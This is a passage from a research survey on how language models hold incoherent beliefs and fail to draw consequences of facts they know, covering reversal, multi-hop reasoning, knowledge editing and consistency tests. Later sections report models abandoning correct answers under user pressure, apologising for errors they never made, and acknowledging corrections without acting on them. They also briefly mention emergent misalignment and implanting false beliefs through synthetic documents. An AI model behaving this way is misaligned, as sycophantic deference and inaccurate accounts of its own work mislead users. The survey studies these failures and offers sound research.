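The preprint also argues that pre-training produces incoherence, even in a model that learns its training text perfectly. Suppose one author thinks Ana is over 40, another thinks she is not, and each writes half of the texts about her. The first author writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the informal ones.

1. Pre-training rewards a model for giving each continuation the probability it has in the training text, given what comes before it.
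2. After a formal passage, the author is the first one with a probability of 0.8. The best possible predictor therefore gives o a probability of 0.8 in a formal context.
3. After an informal passage, that probability is only 0.2, so the predictor gives o a probability of 0.2.
4. A bettor sells a bet on o at 0.8 in the formal context and buys one at 0.2 in the informal context. The payouts cancel whether or not Ana is over 40, and the bettor keeps 0.6.

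In general the two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely style goes with authorship and is 0.6 here. The preprint gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, but this is the total from two unit bets, so the profit per unit staked is ρ/2. The model's credences are coherent within each context, as they were in the voting example with three authors, but here they conflict across contexts. More training text would not remove this conflict, because the model already matches its training text exactly.

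One objection is that the model is responding rationally, since style in the training text really is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that style stops being evidence when people start to use the model. Asking about Ana casually, for example, does not change her age. Pre-training does not teach the model to give the same answer whichever way the question is asked, so the fault lies in a mismatch between what the training rewards and what users need.

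The proof uses only Bayes' rule and some cancellation, and it seems sound. It is less clear how much it explains about current models, because it describes a perfect predictor that treats a user's question as another piece of its training text, whereas developers train chatbots further to answer questions. There must also be other causes of incoherence, because Betz and Richardson found incoherent credences even in models trained on consistent texts in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*.

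### Results on small models

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence in four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The questions were about fictional objects and real facts, and came in three formats, two in Russian and one in English. He had decided to abandon the project if the median profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, which met that condition. He then looked for problems that the median might have hidden, so the findings that follow are exploratory.

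Bets across two of the formats guaranteed an average profit per unit of 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.021 against the 3-billion and 0.064 against the 7-billion. The largest model was almost coherent on capital cities, but the median profit against it was above 0.4 on questions about which of two mountains was higher and which of two rivers was longer. We would expect this pattern from the disagreeing-authors argument, but differences in how well the formats worked could also produce it. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic letter labelling an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the answers.

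The low scores within a format may also be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly everything. Such a model can pass the negation check by giving a claim a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0, even if the claim is false.

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion model with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make by combining bets on two claims. This almost eliminated incoherence between claims and their negations, but in two of the four runs the model became coherent by giving credences that did not track the truth. Some settled at 0.5, and others became extreme. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities largely solved this. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only to answer questions. The average profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and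 the models answered factual questions slightly more accurately.

Part of this effect came from the reward for accuracy, which reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 without the penalty but made no improvement across formats. The method was less stable in the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs lost its accuracy on facts, although different settings prevented this in a small follow-up. Nobody has independently reviewed or repeated the experiments, and Dragonevskiy kept the advance plans in his own files instead of a public registry.

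## Consequences that language models fail to draw from facts they state

In the incomplete Ana case, a language model affirms both premises but says it does not know whether Ana is over 40. Researchers have found similar failures in many models, often by teaching them invented facts so that it is clear what the models learned. Any of three limits could produce the reply in the Ana case.

- Storage: the model lacks one of the premises, or has it only in a form it cannot use. For example, it might be able to complete one memorised sentence about the committee but do nothing else with the fact.
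- Retrieval: the model has both premises, but the question doesn't call up one of them. A question about Ana's age might not bring up her place on the committee.
- Combination: both premises are available while the model works out its answer, but it doesn't put them together.

A model fails to draw a consequence when it has the premises but does not retrieve or combine them. If it lacks a premise, it has no consequence to draw, and "I do not know" is the right answer.

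### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave OpenAI's early model GPT-3 extra training on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. When the model was then given a description and had to supply the name, it was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned description first, and 0% of the time for facts it had learned name first. For the name-first facts, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did a model trained on a larger set of facts.

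The two orders are logically equivalent, so on the standard account anyone who believes one believes the other. Not every sentence with "is" can be reversed this way. "Ana is a committee member" does not imply that the committee member is Ana, since there may be others. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that each relation needs its own inverse, such as "child of" for "parent of".

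Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. Its correct answers gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. These results are weaker evidence than those from the experiment on invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated these relationships in each direction.

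Their tentative explanation is that training only rewards a model for predicting what comes next. Learning to continue "Daphne Barrington is" may change the model's internal representation of her name so that it carries information about the title, but that step doesn't require the representation of the title to carry information about her. This is like Elga and Rayo's phone book, which is little use to someone who knows only the apartment.

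Changing the training can remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success from changing only the training data.

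These remedies may not teach a model to infer one direction from the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two of them on four reversal benchmarks. Both remedies worked only when training made the model predict the name it would later have to supply, and the model's internal representations suggested that it stored the two directions separately. If so, the model has learned the reversed statement as an additional fact.

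The original result has held up for newly taught facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and again found accuracy near zero. But when they taught the model a whole hierarchy of invented categories, it got some reversals right. They suggest that other facts it had learned helped. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" might arrive at "eagles are birds" by association rather than deduction, because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

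The gap in recent models is much smaller for real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from about nine points to two. Well-known facts tend to appear in both orders in a large body of text, so a model often doesn't need to reverse them.

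In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it. The result shows that models have the original fact, but not whether they have also stored the reverse, because a multiple-choice question includes the missing name among its options. A model could start from each name, recall the description in the direction it learned, and see which one matches. The model couldn't do this in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, where the options were not in the prompt. Written reasoning might help in the same way as multiple-choice options, by letting a model list candidates and check them.

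### Two-step questions without written steps

The inference about Ana takes two steps, from Ana to the committee and from the committee to the age of its members. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested two-step inferences using pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training also included, as examples, the two-step question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer. For the other 243, the models learned the individual facts very well and could usually answer the two-step question if they reasoned in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

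A model can have both facts and still miss the answer because a transformer, the design behind these models, passes each piece of text once through a fixed stack of layers.

1. The question asks where Russ's spouse comes from. Lower layers look up Russ's spouse and form an internal representation of Hay.
2. The model now has to look up Hay's birthplace. If the layers that store this fact are below the point where Hay's representation formed, the computation has already passed them.
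3. The top layer then has to produce a city without using the fact about Hay.
4. If the model writes "Hay" before answering, the name becomes part of the text and goes in at the bottom. All the layers are available for the next lookup.

Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed near chance. They suggest that the representation has the wrong form. The model learns separately to produce "Hay" as an answer and to respond to "Hay" as a cue, and a representation suited to the first task may not work for the second.

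Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The model learned all the individual facts, but only some of them also appeared in two-step training examples. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second step used a fact from those examples, but accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had appeared only on its own.

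The lower layers identified the linking entity correctly. Zhang and colleagues replaced its representation with one taken from a different question about the same entity, and late in training the model still usually gave the right answer. The upper layers caused the failure. When a fact appears in training only on its own, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output and never learn to look the fact up. When Zhang and colleagues passed the result through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on every type of two-step question.

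This may also explain a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. They taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked for facts about each person's favourite, such as who created it. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written reasoning, far above chance. The second step used a fact from pre-training, and the pre-training text probably included many sentences that required that fact as a second step. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

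The problem persists in later tests. In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered all the single-step questions correctly still got only about 60% of the corresponding multi-step questions right when they answered directly.

### Edited facts that do not spread

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a model after training, usually by adjusting a small part of its weights, the numbers that training sets. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to find out what else changes. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the test's six criteria check that the edit spreads:

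- Logic: Prince is now Nicholas's brother.
- Facts beyond the edit: Nicholas's profession is now the profession of one of Prince's siblings.
- Facts leading to the edit: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Nicholas as a brother.
- Other names: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two check that Prince keeps his existing siblings and that unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

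Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on the tests across the older models. They nearly always handled other names for the edited subject, but did much worse on the logic tests. ROME, a method that changes the weights behind one association, passed 53.8% of the logic tests for random facts on the model GPT-J, but only 5.5% for facts about popular people. More facts depend on a popular person, so more need updating after an edit. A plausible reason for the failures is that an edit changes the answer to one cue, while each related fact has its own cue and stored answer.

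Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures by type. With ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave no answer in 45% of them, for example by outputting "unknown". In 20.5% it gave the old answer, and in 34.5% it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. Giving no answer resembles the incomplete Ana case, and giving the old answer resembles the contradictory one. The remaining failures may just show that the edit damaged the model.

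Some of these failures may not be failures of logic. In one of the study's examples, moving Lionel Messi to the football club Inter Miami should change his country of residence, but a person can play for a club in one country and live in another. Many of the edits also introduce false claims, and a model's training data includes a great deal of text about Paris, which is good evidence against the claim that London is the capital of France. Rejecting the new claim may be the better response, as in Harman's example of the birth certificate.

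A different method, training a model on generated documents, often makes changes spread to related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents supporting a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the claim when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers also tested a more recent version of surgical editing, which mostly failed to produce such effects.

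But the documents described a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so the model may have learned some consequences directly from them instead of inferring them. This explanation is less plausible for more remote effects. For example, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The model's belief in the false law also seems divided, because it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

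### Facts in the prompt, in the weights and in written reasoning

In all three lines of research, models do better when the relevant facts are in the prompt. The table compares results for immediate answers and written reasoning where researchers tested both.

| Task | Facts in the weights, immediate answer | Facts in the prompt, immediate answer | Facts in the weights, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
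| Reversing invented facts (GPT-3, Berglund and colleagues) | about 0% | nearly 100% | not reported |
| Reversing real facts (GPT-5, Calderon and colleagues) | 74% | not tested | about 93% |
| Combining two invented facts (Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues) | chance | above chance | high |
| Logic tests on edits about popular people (LLaMA 7B, Cohen and colleagues) | 22% | 57% | not reported |

A model that reverses a fact in its prompt can make the inference, so when it fails to reverse the same fact stored in its weights, the problem is in how it stores or retrieves the fact. Balesni and colleagues found that putting both facts in the same training document also helped, though this may be because the model learned to link Russ directly to Showing.

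Language models can fail to draw a consequence even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on prompts of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said who shared a birth year with whom, and the last asked a question. If the prompt said Ana was born in the same year as Bob, for example, the question might be when Ana was born. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The models didn't need to recall anything from training, so their errors were almost entirely failures to combine the stated facts.

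Stronger models also struggle when they have more facts to combine. *CRiT-QA* (2026) gives models the facts for questions of two, three or four steps, along with misleading passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the correct answer exactly on 44.9% of two-step questions, 45.1% of three-step questions and 40.7% of four-step questions. We would expect the decline at four steps if processing capacity is the limit. However, each added step also brought another set of misleading passages, so the extra inference may not have caused the decline.

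### Whether the models had the knowledge

The most direct way to answer the objection that these models never knew the premises is to test each premise separately and count only the cases where the model passes. Balesni and colleagues did this, and so did Cohen and colleagues, who required that the edit had worked and that the model could already supply the related facts. However, the cases that pass may not be typical. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran RippleEdits on newer models with 100 edits, of which between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the condition. It warns against comparing the scores directly, because each one covers a different set of edits.

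The models that failed to find the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately could find it by writing out the steps, with no change to their weights, so they must have stored both facts in a usable form. This helps to answer the objection that a model may pass a test on a single fact only by repeating a phrase. *Omanic* reports that the more single steps a model got wrong, the less written reasoning helped it, and that with three wrong steps the benefit disappeared. Reasoning seems to help models use facts they have but do little to replace facts they lack.

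Calderon and colleagues addressed the objection for single facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, with the answer removed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. When models designed for reasoning wrote out their reasoning, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

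Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test or question would appear to store 99% of facts and recall only 66%. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because recall failed more often for facts from less visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but its recall of stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

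The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an inference when it has only memorised the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess. To prevent such guesses, they leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. Using invented facts rules out this shortcut more completely.

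For the reversal curse, the objection is partly about what counts as knowledge. A model that has learned only that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" may have no stored entry that leads from the title to her name. On a view like Konolige's, where beliefs are sentences that a believer stores or derives, the model doesn't yet believe the reverse, while on the possible-worlds account it already does so implicitly. On either view, the model needs no further information about her to work out who directed it.

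### Which limits awareness describes

The concept of awareness fits retrieval failures best. A model that has learned a fact but fails to retrieve it resembles the student in Kubono and Tojo's geometry exam who has learned the theorem but doesn't have it in mind. Awareness doesn't describe cases where a premise is missing, because someone who has never learned that Ana is on the committee has no implicit belief about her age to become aware of.

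Combination failures fit only the more demanding sense of awareness, in which being aware of a claim means being able to derive it within a given time. In the birth-year test, every premise was in the prompt and the question mentioned the person concerned. The premises were therefore available to the models in any ordinary sense, but the models fell short in computing what followed from them.

Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models fail at least some two-step questions because they don't retrieve a fact that they can state on its own. The model identifies Hay, but in a form that doesn't call up her birthplace, so it never has both facts available at once. A tester who saw only the answers could not tell this from a failure to combine the two facts.

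## How to tell bounded awareness from incoherent belief

A language model could give the same three conflicting answers about Ana whether it missed the conflict, noticed it, or had no settled belief about her. A tester has to vary the procedure and see how the answers change to tell these cases apart.

### What each diagnosis predicts

The table gives predictions for six changes. No published study appears to have tried all six on one model, so the table is a reconstruction. It assumes that the model accepted m ("Ana is on the committee") and m → o ("if she is, she is over 40") when asked about each separately.

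| Change to the procedure | Undrawn consequence | Divided belief | Incoherent belief | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present the claims together | the model often draws the conclusion | it gives up one of the claims | it recognises the conflict and keeps every claim | answers change about as often as with unrelated claims |
| Name the missing consequence | it accepts the consequence | it accepts it and stops saying 35, or gives up a premise | it accepts it and still says 35 | it may accept the consequence or its opposite |
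| Allow more reasoning | fewer failures | fewer failures, if the reasoning brings up the other part | little change | answers still vary between runs |
| Repeat the question in new sessions | the same missing answer | the same answer to the same kind of question | the same contradiction | different answers |
| Lengthen the derivation | more failures | more failures across sessions, but few once all the claims are together | little change | no clear pattern |
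| Check later in the same session | the conclusion lasts and guides other answers | the correction lasts and guides other answers | the contradiction remains | the answer drifts |

Repeating the question is the easiest change to make and should come first, because the other results mean little if the answers vary even when the question stays the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude Opus 5 would reject engineering problems that contained a flaw. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 problems in three early runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompts. It is unclear from the data whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers normally vary this much.

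How much answers vary also depends on the subject. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports 30 answers to each of 12 questions. Self-referential questions, such as ones about consciousness, had instability scores of 0.295 to 0.384, while open questions in philosophy scored about 0.18 to 0.20. Questions with verifiable answers scored 0.063 to 0.187, even though all 30 answers to each were correct. Because replies can vary while the answer stays the same, a tester looking for unsettled beliefs should check whether the answer itself changes.

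A tester could lengthen the derivation by replacing the rule about age with three rules: every committee member founded the club, every founder joined by 1990, and everyone who joined by 1990 is over 40. The conclusion about Ana now takes three steps instead of one. The tester has to check that the model accepts each new premise, or failures will increase because it rejects some of them.

The later check has to happen in the same session, or in one that keeps the conversation, because a new session would undo even a sincere correction. After some unrelated questions, the tester might ask for Ana's year of birth or a guest list for an over-40s dinner. A model that had only learned to repeat "over 40" could still calculate her year of birth as if she were 35.

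### Sixty contradictions

In the invented test of 1,000 items, the model contradicted itself on 60, accepting both premises and denying the conclusion. Suppose a tester presents the three claims from each of these items together and asks which ones the model still accepts. In 45 of the 60, it revises its answers to make them consistent, either by accepting the conclusion or by rejecting a premise, such as the claim that Ana is on the committee.

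The model may have changed some of these answers only because the tester asked again or because the prompt was longer. To measure this, the tester asks about Ana again, but with unrelated claims of similar length, such as two facts about Bob's car. The answers become consistent in 12 of the 60 items. If those 12 would also have changed in the joint presentation, seeing the conflict explains at most 45 − 12 = 33 repairs. That is 55% of the contradictions, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

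The 33 repairs are an upper limit because joint presentation, unlike the unrelated version, also contains information that could supply the answer and may suggest that the tester suspects a mistake.

For each of the 15 remaining contradictions, the tester can ask the model whether the three claims can all be true. Suppose it answers yes in nine cases. In those, it has missed the conflict even with all three claims in the prompt. In the other six, it answers no but continues to affirm each claim. Only these six are candidates for incoherent belief in the narrow sense, and the tester should repeat them to check that the answers are stable.

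### Other explanations for a repair

Four other explanations could account for some of the 33 repairs, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt supplies the answer | Show the premises but leave out the conclusion |
| The model defers to the questioner | Argue just as firmly for a false conclusion, and challenge answers that were already consistent |
| The model copies its earlier answer | Hide that answer, or attribute it to another model |
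| The model forms a new belief | Include a premise that the model rejected, and see whether it reasons from that too |

An experiment in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) illustrates the problems of supplied answers and deference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways. When the user stated the correct answer without saying that the model was wrong, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%). When the user stated a plausible wrong answer instead, it abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers (65%). The comparison isn't exact, because the model was probably less sure of its wrong answers. Still, it suggests that the model made most of the corrections by adopting whatever answer the user offered.

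When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model changed 71 correct answers and fixed 12 errors. So challenging a model about Ana's age could make it change its answer without detecting the conflict.

Tran also gave the models a sentence from a relevant document as evidence. Of the errors that remained after the question was repeated once, the models corrected 67% to 76%, depending on the model, when the sentence contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when it didn't. The questions tested isolated facts, so a sentence without the answer often gave the model nothing from which to infer it. In Ana's case, a tester can show m and m → o and leave out the conclusion, so that a repair requires at least one inference.

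Deference also varies with the subject. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of nine models, nudges toward the right answer changed factual judgments 40% of the time, while nudges toward a wrong answer changed them 32% of the time. On moral questions, nudges in either direction changed answers about equally often. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that misleading follow-up questions made the answer 36 more common for every model tested except GPT. The effect was much larger for Claude, DeepSeek and Phi when the original question had no answer. This suggests that models defer most when they have no settled answer of their own.

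A contradiction can seem to persist when the model is only repeating a statement, such as "Ana is 35", that is already in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes a model that tended to keep its original answer when that answer was visible. This tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. A tester could present the answer about Ana's age both ways. If the model keeps the answer more often when it is attributed to itself, the tester could treat the difference as a bias toward its own earlier answers.

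*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a design that could separate copying from deference. A model chooses between two responses, and the user then calmly refers to the one it rejected as the one it preferred. In a second condition, the user describes the choice correctly but presses the model to reconsider. In a control condition, the user does neither. In Ana's case, the user might claim that the model had said she was 52. If the model accepted this, its later agreement that its answers conflicted would be weak evidence that it had recognized the conflict.

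A model may apologise for a mistake it didn't make. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), a program secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's output while it was being written. After one "the" became "rowboat", Qwen2.5-72B wrote that the word was its mistake and that it had meant to write something else. An apology for giving Ana's age as 35 would therefore be weak evidence that the model had recognised a conflict in its beliefs.

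It is harder to rule out that presenting the premises together creates a new belief. Suppose the model has consistently denied that Bob is on the committee. The tester puts "Bob is on the committee" in a prompt with the rule about age, then asks how old Bob is. If the model concludes that Bob is over 40 as readily as it does for Ana, it may be reasoning only from the prompt. In that case, its consistent answer about Ana would show that it can use the premises, but not that it already believed them.

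Presenting questions together can also change the judgments being compared. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 rules for chatbots and asked whether 500 conversations broke them. When a model judged all the rules in one response, its overall verdict almost always matched its verdicts on the individual rules in that response, but often conflicted with the verdicts it gave when it judged each rule in a separate session. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 considered only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that a chatbot's reply about melatonin for a ten-year-old broke the rule, but it found no violation when it considered the whole list.

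Between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were toward leniency. The models were consistent within one response partly because they judged the rules differently there. This may be reasonable for rules, since lawyers also interpret a provision in light of the rest of the law. It would be harder to justify a model changing its answer about Ana's age when the prompt also mentions her committee.

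### Showing a model the conflict

A researcher could test the diagnoses directly by collecting contradictory answers from separate sessions, showing them to the same model, and checking whether any correction carries over to later questions. No published experiment seems to do all of this, but several do part of it.

Some models overlook conflicts even when every claim is in the prompt. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models read contradictory statements about where invented objects were and could either work out how two objects were related or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The low scores may partly reflect a tendency to give the requested answer without checking the premises.

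Other models report conflicts that don't exist. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) includes 108 sets of statements that refer to each other's truth in a circle but have a consistent solution. Models called these sets inconsistent in 43% of their answers, compared with 16% for similar sets without the circularity. A tester who asks whether the claims about Ana can all be true should therefore also include consistent sets. If the model calls those inconsistent too, its answer about Ana is not good evidence that it has noticed a conflict.

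Models don't always correct a problem they notice. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a user's correction with how often they revised their work. On coding tasks, they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and made 86.4% of the revisions, so in at least 7.1% of cases they acknowledged the correction without acting on it. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised 94.3%. Diagnosing incoherent belief therefore requires measuring separately what a model writes about a conflict and what it does afterwards.

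Models can also keep a wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Of the 81 trivia errors that remained after Tran first repeated the question, asking again through the fifth turn corrected only two, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. This consistency may not reflect settled false beliefs, because Tran had turned off random sampling, which can make an unsettled answer look stable. A better test of stability would sample with some randomness or reword the question.

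*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) comes closer to testing how a model resolves a conflict. It challenges positions that models have expressed on 12 health science claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. This design could show whether a model in Ana's case is deferring to authority or revising a belief. A model that defers should give up its answer of "35" when an expert contradicts it without evidence, while one that is revising a belief should respond more to a birth certificate.

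### More claims and more reasoning

The prediction about longer derivations has some support, since models that know two facts individually often fail to combine them without written reasoning. Liao and colleagues provide a rough test with longer lists of rules. The proportion of conversations with inconsistent verdicts rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57.

But adding rules to a list doesn't lengthen a chain of inference, and it makes a conflict more likely by chance. If a model judging each rule separately had an independent 1% chance per rule of wrongly finding a violation, at least one false alarm would occur in 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57. Random error can't explain why the changes went so consistently toward leniency, but it may explain part of the growth. A cleaner test would keep the number of claims fixed and vary how many of them the model needs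 for the conclusion.

In Gu and Chen's tests, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini but did not raise GPT-5.4's overall score. However, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 97.7% on the questions that didn't involve words like "every" and "some", so its lack of overall improvement is weak evidence of incoherent belief.

A model may also have no settled answer until it has done some reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) stopped models partway through a problem and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. A stable but mistaken belief should have produced the same wrong answer to both wordings. If the model says Ana is 35 before reasoning and over 40 afterwards, it may have formed its belief in the meantime, so the change alone doesn't show that it had forgotten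 or overlooked anything.

### A secret number that changes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether models could keep to a choice they had not written down. A model received a list of ten numbers between 0 and 99, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions from another model that was trying to guess it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen, so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the game. In a second version, the model chose from ten named things, such as animals.

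| Model | Turns on which the number changed | Turns on which the thing changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The choice changed at least once in almost every game. Luo and colleagues had turned off random sampling for most of the models, so sampling can't be the main cause. The changes mostly stopped when the prompt stated the chosen target.

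The table predicts this pattern when there is no settled belief, but the players' public answers often didn't reveal it. GPT-4o changed its number in every game without contradicting an earlier answer, so a tester who saw only the game would have judged it consistent. Reasoning reduced the share of DeepSeek's number games with a contradiction from 81% to 29%, even though its secret number changed more often.

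The models may never have chosen a number. In that case, each private question would have prompted a new choice that fitted the answers so far. Random choices from ten numbers would change on about 90% of turns at first, and less often as guesses ruled numbers out. Most of the observed rates are well below that, but a model that always favoured certain numbers could produce such low rates without remembering its earlier choices.

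Luo and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its private answers close to its first one. This reduced the change rate from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself publicly in every game. Training it simply to reproduce suitable private answers reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but the change rate fell only to 32%. So training can improve either the stability of a model's commitment or the consistency of its answers without improving the other much.

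A secret choice also differs from a belief about the world. If a model learned during training that Ana is on the committee, its weights may store that fact across sessions, but they store nothing about a number it chose a moment ago. The experiment therefore shows that models can appear to have a stable commitment when they lack one, but not that their factual beliefs drift at the same rate.

### What a model says in a role

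A model playing a role can give contradictory answers even when its own belief is stable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

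Sturgeon and colleagues created the roles in several ways. They gave some models only instructions or a set of biographical questions and answers. They trained others further, either on 300 in-character examples or with a more thorough method called Open Character Training, which also trains the model on the character's views and self-descriptions. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model endorse harmful views more widely.

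They measured belief in three ways. A probe, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, gave each claim a score based on the model's internal activations, with 0 as the average for false statements and 1 for true ones. The researchers also put a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

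| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character examples convincingly identified itself as the character in 98% of replies, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. It often did so without leaving the role, which suggests it had not simply stopped acting. It defended true claims from the character's era 65% of the time. Instructions and biographical examples also changed models' answers but did not change the probe scores much.

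On this evidence, a model that says Ana is 35 while playing a character but over 40 otherwise does not necessarily have contradictory beliefs. The same answers would be harder to dismiss as acting after more intensive training. The model with Open Character Training usually defended its character's beliefs and used them in reasoning, and it denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

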